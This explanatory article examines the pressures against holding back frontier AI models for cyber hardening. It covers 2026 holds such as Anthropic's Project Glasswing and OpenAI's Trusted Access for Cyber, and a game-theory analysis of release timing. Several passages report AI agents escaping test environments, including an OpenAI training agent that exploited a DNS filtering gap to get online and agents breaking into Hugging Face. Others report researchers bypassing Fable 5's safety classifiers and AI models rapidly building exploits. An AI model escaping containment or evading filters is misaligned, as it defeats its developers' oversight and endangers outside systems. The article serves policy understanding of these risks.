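# Competitive and geopolitical pressure against delaying frontier AI releases for cyber hardening

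## What does it mean to delay an AI model for cyber hardening?

Frontier AI models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, have become good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, and let only selected organizations use it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, and that the software's maintainers had so far fully fixed fewer than 1% of the model's findings.

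One response to a backlog like that is a hold, which is a decision to postpone some use of a finished model. A hold is meant to allow time for hardening, which means finding and fixing flaws and improving detection and recovery so that attacks succeed less often. It costs the developer money, and because rival companies and countries are building similar models, a developer that waits may fall behind without protecting anyone. Whether the wait is worth it depends largely on how long defenders need and how soon somebody else has an equally capable model.

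### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that an attacker could use to crash it, read its data or take it over. Many are small programming mistakes. Carlini and colleagues describe one in FFmpeg, a library that many video services rely on. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to, where 65,535 means "no slice." A normal frame has only a few slices, but an attacker can build one with 65,536. One slice then gets the number 65,535, so the program treats empty space as part of the picture, writes outside its own memory and crashes. The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, and neither human reviewers nor automated testing caught it.

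An exploit is the tool or input an attacker uses to take advantage of a vulnerability. A known vulnerability can still be hard to exploit. Carlini and colleagues, for example, thought it would be hard to build a working exploit for the FFmpeg flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes a vulnerability.

"Zero-day" has several meanings. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *zero day attack* as an attack on a previously unknown vulnerability. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists several competing meanings of "zero-day", including one that requires only that no fix exists yet. Here, a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, and an N-day is one that is already public but that some users have not yet patched.

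Researchers who find a zero-day usually tell the vendor privately, give it time to prepare a fix, and publish afterwards, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Anthropic's deadline for publishing the details is 90 days after its report, plus up to 45 more.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them refuse a customer, block a request or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer cannot recall it, so any delay has to come before publication.

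### One flaw from discovery to protection

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, published by CERT/CC, a center that has coordinated the disclosure of vulnerabilities since 1988, describes the steps defenders take to fix a vulnerability. A researcher discovers the flaw and reports it. The vendor checks the report, ranks it against the others in the queue, and writes and tests a fix. The public announcement follows, and then deployment, when the people who run the software install the patch. Most of those people don't work for the vendor, so a vendor can finish a patch and still have to wait for a million website owners to install it. The time they take is the patch adoption lag.

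PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP, shows how long it can take to fix a vulnerability after it is found. PHP runs on around 70% of the world's websites. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) recounts that in early August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif, working with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to take over machines running PHP. A working group then spent about ten weeks repairing the flaws in secret, changing some 200 files and writing more than 10,000 lines of code. Repair was the slow part, and it could have started sooner. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that a small team of maintainers had known of the bug long before Calif found it.

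The flaws did not stay entirely secret until the official patches came out on October 21. The day before, their catalog numbers appeared on forums, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its own exploit working. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to October 17 and says that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out, when many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP. Website operators around the world took their services offline as a precaution. Popular AI (2026) pointed out, in an article also titled *PHP2Shell*, that this downtime is not evidence that attackers got in. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether defenders had overreacted.

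An attacker has fewer steps to complete than a defender, because the attacker has to find a flaw and build a working exploit but doesn't have to persuade a vendor to fix the flaw or wait for users to install the patch. Once a vendor publishes a patch, an attacker can also skip the search by comparing the old code with the new to work out what the flaw was.

Turning a published security fix into a working attack used to be slow, specialized work. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI models speed this up. They gave Anthropic's models 18 published security fixes for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. One model, Mythos Preview, built its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in roughly 12 hours. The same fixes had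 taken a median of 19 days to get from Firefox's public source code to a release for users. On Windows, where the model had no source code to read, it built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic patching service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own models with the safeguards against misuse switched off, and the Firefox tests used only the JavaScript engine, not the whole browser. An exploit is also only one part of an attack, since the attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Even so, these limitations are unlikely to account for the gap between hours and weeks.

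### Why the difference is a reason to wait

Suppose that, after getting a model, defenders need *D* days to patch their machines and attackers need *A* days to build a working exploit. If both sides get the model on the same day, machines are exposed for *D* − *A* days. If defenders get it *H* days earlier, the exposure falls to *D* − *A* − *H* days.

Suppose, as a hypothetical but plausible example, that a vendor takes 90 days to produce a fix, users take another 30 to install it, and an attacker needs one day to exploit the flaw. If defenders and attackers get the model on the same day, users are exposed for 119 days. Giving defenders a 30-day head start reduces that to 89, so a few weeks help but only partly cover a slow repair. This calculation overstates the danger from any single flaw, because the attacker may never find it, but understates the danger to a large organization, which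 has many flaws and can be seriously harmed through just one.

The worry behind a delay is the transition period, when the tool is new and the old flaws are still there. It doesn't depend on AI favoring attackers permanently, and Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favor defenders in the long run. They point to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random inputs to see what breaks. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers are now a standard tool of defense. Similarly, the skills that make Mythos Preview better at exploiting flaws also make it better at patching them.

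### Four kinds of delay

In an essay on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several slowdowns, and some of the press confused them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, presented the six-week delay as a delay to the public release of the company's latest model. But the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a model that did not yet exist, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. For hardening, delaying pretraining is quite different from delaying a release.

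**Holding general release** keeps a finished model from paying customers and the public. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use for fake news. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how the company released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. Holding release denies attackers one tool for finding new flaws and for working backwards from patches, but it doesn't fix the flaws or take away the tools attackers already have. In the Firefox tests, Claude Opus 4.8, which was already on sale, built two exploits with its safeguards off. A developer may also hold release for reasons other than giving others time to patch. Anthropic paused general release in late 2026 to improve the filters that catch misuse of the model, and Amodei announced this pause separately from the six weeks.

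**A defender-first window** is a period in which selected defenders can use a model and the public cannot. The best-known case is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave large software and infrastructure companies early access to Mythos Preview. Of the four kinds of delay, only this one uses the new model to work on the flaws, and most of the hardening value of holding back general release comes from it. However, the model can find flaws faster than maintainers can check reports and write fixes, and using it doesn't ensure that anyone installs the patches. Defenders outside the chosen group benefit only when a fix reaches software they use, and every fix a partner publishes also gives attackers a clue about the flaw.

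**Limiting internal use** restricts what the developer's own staff and systems may do with a finished model. Anthropic has done this while it strengthened its monitoring, after models from several companies escaped their test environments over the summer and in some cases hacked real systems. It has also said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable ones, in order to slow the loop in which AI builds better AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used a forecasting model and found that 14-day waits would postpone superintelligence by only 37 days, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

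Limits on internal use do little directly for hardening, beyond protecting outsiders from the developer's own runaway agents, and a careless limit could do harm. Anthropic's staff found those thousands of flaws by using Mythos Preview in-house, so a ban on all internal use would have stopped the search. The 14-day rule avoids this problem because it covers only research on capabilities.

**A training delay** means starting or resuming training later. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security around its weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. A training delay postpones a stronger model only for the developer that delays, and defenders can use the extra weeks to work through existing bug reports with existing tools. But flaws that only the stronger model could find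 stay hidden until it is trained. Better security for the weights helps indirectly by making them harder to steal.

### Who decides, and what pushes against waiting

A developer can choose any of the four without waiting for anyone else, as Anthropic did. The most immediate pressure on the developer is commercial. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look careful about safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lose customers to a more capable rival.

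Several developers could ease that pressure by waiting together, as long as they all kept to the delay. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people have signed. It says that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on their own, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to build the means to slow down deliberately. The request concerns automated AI research rather than cyber hardening, but the difficulty of moving first is the same.

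A government can make a delay for cyber hardening voluntary or mandatory, and the United States has so far kept it voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary arrangement for any "covered frontier model," a model that the government designates for early review because of its cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not create a power to require a license before release.

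Several governments could agree on timing. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making AI safe needs many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. Hardening may need less time, but that lead still limits how long the US can wait alone. The pressure is strategic because each government fears that another will use the pause to get ahead. Amodei favors slowing down, but still writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

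Other pressures bear on whoever decides:

- A substitute, meaning another model, stolen copy or service good enough for the same cyber task, can make a hold pointless. Amodei puts US developers rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.
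- Defenders who are not on the access list go without the tool for as long as the hold lasts.
- A finished model sitting on a server is something to steal, and the longer it is the only one of its kind, the more a thief gains by taking it.

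## What happened when developers held models back in 2026?

The usual precedent for holding back a finished model is GPT-2. OpenAI published the smallest version in February 2019 and held back the largest until November, about nine months later. It published the weights each time, so it could not undo any release.

By 2026 the leading US developers mostly kept their model weights private, so they could give a few customers access to a model, withdraw that access, or release the model with some abilities blocked. They did all three that year, so the length of a hold depends on which kind of access one counts. Anthropic's hold on its Mythos models ended after 63 days for most uses, but it was still in force in October for advanced cybersecurity work.

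| What the developer held back | From whom | How long | Stated reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | The public | About nine months in 2019 | Fake news and other misuse | OpenAI published the weights |
| Mythos-class models, for most uses | Everyone except selected partners | April 7 to June 9 | Risk of cyberattacks | Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters |
| Mythos-class models, for advanced cyber work | Everyone except selected partners | Still in force in October | Risk of cyberattacks | No general release; vetted professionals could apply |
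| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All customers | June 12 to July 1 for Fable 5 | US government order | Anthropic added a filter and the government lifted the order |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Everyone except vetted defenders | From May 7, with no end date | The model refuses fewer risky requests | OpenAI expected to widen access over time |
| OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI's own researchers | September 20 to October 1 | An agent got onto the internet | OpenAI resumed with the internet blocked |

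### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The public first learned of Mythos when a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft blog post, Platformer reported in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In the draft, Anthropic warned of a coming wave of models that would "far outpace the efforts of defenders." On April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It expected similar abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and it wanted defenders to start work before then.

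Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had 11 launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Defenders' head start began before the announcement, since many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

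Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short chunks of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organizations to help the people who maintain free software, who would have to deal with many of the bug reports.

Before the launch, Anthropic's staff used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine. The maintainers of both systems had patched these flaws by the time of the launch. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model found in its Firefox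 browser.

By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic described checking, reporting and patching these flaws as the new bottleneck.

On the same day, Anthropic said it would add about 150 organizations, which Reuters described as a fourfold expansion in *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026). The new organizations came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware, which the first group had mostly left out. So for the first eight weeks of the hold, few of the organizations that run hospitals and water systems could use the model themselves. Anthropic estimated that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, which helps to explain why it started with the makers of widely used software. But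 it also wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, far more than the 200 or so partners. Some outsiders also got into Mythos Preview without permission.

### When ordinary customers got a Mythos-class model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was a new model in the same class as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic called it more capable than anything it had made generally available before. The same day, Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity filters.

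The filters kept the cyber part of the hold going. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate AI systems that check each conversation for signs of misuse. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice. Most questions about biology and chemistry also went to Opus 4.8, as did suspected attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions never triggered a switch. It also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. Bloomberg's headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was roughly accurate.

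In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, though those tests did not include attempts to get around the classifiers. Other testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behavior. Participants in a public bounty program found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made some progress toward one in a short trial.

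The timing is a little odd, because only a week before the release Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built the safeguards that a general release would need. Anthropic later said it had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch, which may partly explain the change. It also seems to have settled for less precise filters than it wanted. On June 2 it had described how hard it was to make safeguards both strong and precise. On June 9 it admitted that Fable 5's filters would block some harmless requests, and said it had accepted this to release the model quickly.

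From the start, Anthropic had tied the end of the hold to its own filters, not to how much software its partners had patched. Under the company's 90-day disclosure deadline, a maintainer who received a report on April 7 still had about four weeks left when Fable 5 came out. If Anthropic had released the model with its cyber abilities intact, the hold would have been too short by the company's own standard. By then, Mythos 5 had written an exploit for an already disclosed Windows flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and Anthropic had no clear timeline for offering the model to more defenders.

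### The models go offline

Three days later, on June 12, Anthropic received a US government export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The order gave no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases.

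The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's filters. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the tests with other models. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but its claim is specific enough for others to check.

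Anthropic trained another classifier, which it said blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, according to Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Defenders regained access more unevenly. Some US organizations could use Mythos 5 again after the government approved them on June 26. When Anthropic published *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) on June 30, it was still negotiating access for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so partners could presumably use Mythos Preview instead. Even so, the order was meant to keep a dangerous tool from attackers, and it also took the best version away from defenders who were using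 it to fix vulnerabilities.

More people have gained access to Mythos-level cyber abilities since then, but only through vetting. On October 6, 182 days after Glasswing launched, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who apply for the tier that suits their work and get a model with fewer blocks. The program covers Mythos 5.1, and existing Glasswing members move into a tier called Specialized Access.

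### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI instead gave more people access. It had started a program called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before the Mythos announcement. Individuals who proved their identity got fewer refusals when they asked for help with security work. On April 14, one week after Anthropic's launch, OpenAI said it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing model that refused fewer requests and could analyze compiled programs without their source code.

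Willison (2026) read this as OpenAI's answer to Mythos and found the announcement hard to follow. Part of the difficulty is that thousands of people could join the program, but only those in its highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI began with a limited group of vetted security companies, organizations and researchers. Two days later, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI named the first organizations taking part, which ranged from open-source security teams to large enterprises.

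The two companies disagreed about who should choose the defenders. Anthropic picked organizations whose software many others depend on. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI objected to having anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and said it wanted objective checks that it could increasingly automate. Anthropic's approach gives the model first to organizations where one repair protects the most people. OpenAI's does more for small firms that no one would have thought to invite, but it relies on an identity check to keep out attackers.

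During Anthropic's hold, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, about two weeks after the Mythos announcement and almost seven weeks before Fable 5. Ordinary customers got it with standard safeguards. On May 7 OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure.

OpenAI illustrated the three levels of access with a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write a working exploit for it but offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and tested it in a controlled setting, but would not try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, given the same request, wrote a program for attacking live sites and checked that it worked on a local test server.

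According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to refuse fewer cyber requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. OpenAI was therefore restricting permission to use capabilities it was already selling behind a filter. Anthropic was in much the same position from June, when it began selling Fable 5. From then on, the public's access to both companies' strongest cyber capabilities depended mainly on how well their filters worked.

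While Anthropic's models were offline, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

### Were the warnings exaggerated?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who used to lead AI research at Meta, called the warnings about Mythos exaggerated. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, thought the risk was credible. Some suspicion was reasonable, because a company also promotes its product when it calls it too dangerous to sell.

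Anthropic may also have waited because it lacked computing capacity. When it released Fable 5, it warned that demand would be very high and planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks until it had enough capacity. It charged two and a half times as much for Mythos Preview as for Fable 5. Anthropic might have struggled to supply a general release in April regardless of the risk. Limited capacity and sincere worry about the risk could both have played a part, and nothing in the public record shows which weighed more.

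Anthropic's claims about the model's capabilities are easier to test, and AISI, a British government body, tested them. Among other measures, AISI tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored well above that trend. AISI had six tasks that it expected to take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth after AISI removed a cap on how much text the model could process.

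AISI also built two simulated company networks for models to attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on the first network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete the attack on the second network, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes several limits of these results. The simulated networks were small and had no defenders, the models started with access that a real attacker would have to gain first, and there were only six long tasks. However, AISI gave the models a simple setup and a small text budget in the main tests, and they would probably have done better with a better setup and a larger budget.

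LeCun's criticism now looks weak on capability. An independent government body found a sharp jump, and the PHP2Shell flaws later showed that AI could help uncover serious holes in widely used software. But the results don't support the idea that Mythos Preview stayed far ahead of other models for long. GPT-5.5, which was somewhat weaker on AISI's tests, was on general sale with filters within weeks. Nobody can say how much harm the hold prevented, because the attacks that would have followed an open release in April can't be observed.

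### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI's best-known pause of the year had a different purpose, which was to fix a gap in its own security. On September 20, an AI agent was practicing search tasks in training and was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system with its own attacks to look for further gaps. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) quoted the company's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not get online.

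OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). During the pause, it withheld the models from its own researchers and closed a hole in its own network. The aim was containment, which means keeping a model inside the systems where its developer has put it. Maintainers of other software received no new tools or bug reports as a result.

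Containment and cybersecurity are connected because a model that is good at breaking into computers is more dangerous to outsiders if it escapes. OpenAI had already slowed down once over this risk, disclosing on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. The pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical," a cybersecurity risk threshold in its own safety rules. When it published the post, it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

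The September escape happened a month after OpenAI described its new controls on internet access. By October 23, the company had decided to cut off internet access entirely during frontier model training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

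## What does waiting cost a developer, and what does it gain?

OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Annualized revenue is an informal measure that extrapolates sales over a short period to a full year. If a new model would add 10% to that revenue, or $5 billion a year, delaying its general release by six weeks would cost 6/52 of $5 billion, or about $0.6 billion.

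That is small next to what OpenAI spends. The company expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, which is about $5 billion every six weeks. The $0.6 billion is also revenue, so the lost profit would be smaller by whatever it costs to run the new model. But the estimate leaves out several things:

- **Lost customers.** Some customers who switch to a rival during the hold won't come back. A model also has a short time at the top. If a rival overtakes it after six months, a six-week hold uses up almost a quarter of its best selling period.
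- **Idle computers.** Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If those bills came due evenly over ten years, which is only a guess, six weeks of computing would cost about $9 billion, and leaving a tenth of it idle would waste $0.9 billion. A developer that is short of capacity, as Anthropic was in June, would simply use the computers for something else.
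- **Staff.** Researchers may leave a company that won't release their work, but they may also leave one that moves too fast. Several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.
- **Data from use.** Customers reveal where a model fails and how people try to misuse it. A defender-first window provides some of this information, but from a narrower group.

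Limits on internal use could hurt a developer more than delaying general release would. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's stock-market filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

Waiting can also benefit a developer. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI, list some advantages of entering a market second. A late entrant can build on the leader's research, see what customers want and learn what regulators will require. The researchers assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage in AI, but acknowledge that this may be wrong.

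### How much of the harm does the developer count?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a simple formula for what a developer gets out of a release decision:

*U* = *π* − *χJ*

Here *π* is the developer's profit, *J* is the expected harm to everyone, with later harm discounted, and *χ* is the share of that harm that the developer counts as its own cost. *χ* would be 1 if the developer had to pay for all the harm and 0 if it ignored the harm.

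Suppose that a six-week hold would cost the developer $0.6 billion in profit and that the developer counts only a tenth of the expected harm (*χ* = 0.1). It will then hold the model only if doing so prevents more than $6 billion of expected harm. The public would want the hold at a much lower figure, somewhere above $0.6 billion, depending on how much customers lose by not having the model. If the expected harm prevented falls between those two figures, the developer releases too early.

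There are good reasons to expect a low *χ*. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers can't easily judge how safe an AI system is, so they can't refuse to pay for an unsafe one. Much of the harm also falls on people who aren't customers. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital, the attack harms the hospital and its patients, who may never have bought anything from the developer.

Other forces also push *χ* up, including lawsuits, regulation, reputation and employees' consciences. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, states that as a public benefit corporation the company is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty doesn't specify a value for *χ*, and Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates how much the company would give up for safety.

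Under the same formula, a developer can also restrict a model too much. Commey notes that selling access to a model, rather than publishing its weights, protects subscription revenue, keeps users dependent and brings in data about how they use the model. The developer gets these benefits even if the restriction gives defenders no head start. A restriction can also increase *J* by keeping the model from defenders who would have used it to prevent attacks, and a developer with a low *χ* mostly ignores that harm too.

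One reason to be a little suspicious of special access programs for cybersecurity is that a company selling vetted access to its strongest cyber model earns money from the vetting. An OpenAI spokesman described cybersecurity as a source of "significant new commercial opportunities," according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. This suspicion applies less to Anthropic's original hold on Mythos Preview, because with enough computing capacity Anthropic would almost certainly have earned more from the general public than from about 200 partners, even at the high price it charged them.

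### Two developers with the same choice

So far the developer has had no rival. Now suppose two developers have each finished an equally capable model, and each must either hold it for six weeks or release it. The numbers below are invented, apart from the $0.6 billion cost of holding:

- If one developer releases while the other holds, customers worth $0.4 billion move to the one that released.
- Attackers need only one of the models. Expected harm is therefore $10 billion if either developer releases, and zero if both hold.
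- Each developer counts a share *χ* of the harm, whichever model the attackers use, because a public backlash or new regulation would hit both companies.

| What happens | Payoff if *χ* is 8% ($ billion) | Payoff if *χ* is 12% ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| It releases, its rival holds | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Both release | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| It holds, its rival releases | −1.8 | −2.2 |

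When *χ* is 8%, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by releasing, whether the rival holds (−0.4 against −0.6) or releases (−0.8 against −1.8). So both release and each gets −0.8, although both would have preferred the −0.6 they would get if both held. A promise to wait won't fix this, because each developer gains by breaking it.

When *χ* is 12%, the developers are in an assurance game, often called a stag hunt. Each would now hold if it were sure its rival would too, because holding would then give it −0.6, against −0.8 for releasing. If the rival releases, releasing is still better.

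Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer is more than 83% confident that its rival will hold too. Holding costs the developer $1 billion whatever the rival does. It gives up $0.6 billion in revenue, plus $0.4 billion in customers it either loses to the rival or fails to win. Holding prevents $10 billion of harm, of which the developer counts $1.2 billion, but only if the rival also holds. If the rival holds with probability *p*, waiting is therefore worthwhile when 1.2*p* is greater than 1. If only $0.1 billion of customers would switch, the threshold would fall to 58%.

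In general, the developer waits if

*p* > (*K* + *S*) / *χH*

where *K* is the revenue lost by holding, *S* is the value of the customers who would switch, and *H* is the harm that a joint hold prevents. If the right-hand side is above 1, no amount of confidence is enough. The developers are then in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as *χH* is greater than *K*. If *χH* is less than *K*, neither developer wants even a joint hold.

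The example assumes that a delay by only one developer protects nobody. If the rival's model were weaker or had better filters, that delay would prevent some harm, and the case for waiting would be stronger.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the whole industry as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Its evidence included the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* and a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that pacing development was "in everyone's interest." But this evidence also fits an assurance game, because in both games every developer prefers that all of them wait rather than that all of them release. The distinction matters because the two games need different solutions. Developers in an assurance game may only need good evidence that the others will wait, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs,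 for example by fining whoever releases first.

Askell and colleagues give a more general rule, under which a company should cooperate when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Here *p* is the probability that the other company cooperates, and the payoffs are *a* if both cooperate, *b* for cooperating alone, *c* for defecting alone and *d* if both defect. Cooperation therefore becomes more attractive with more trust, a bigger benefit from cooperating together, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, or a worse result when both defect.

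They also note that repeating the game makes cooperation easier, because a company that breaks a promise can expect its rivals to retaliate next time. Repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like an assurance game. Frontier developers release several models a year, so they have many chances to retaliate. The threat of retaliation helps less if progress becomes so fast that one release could decide the contest.

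A promise to hold a model is also easier to check than a promise to test it carefully, because everyone can see a general release on the day it happens. But filters make it harder to say what counts as a release. When Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with its cyber abilities blocked, a rival could have seen that as either keeping or ending the hold.

### How much caution can a leader afford?

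*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity *e*, which ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

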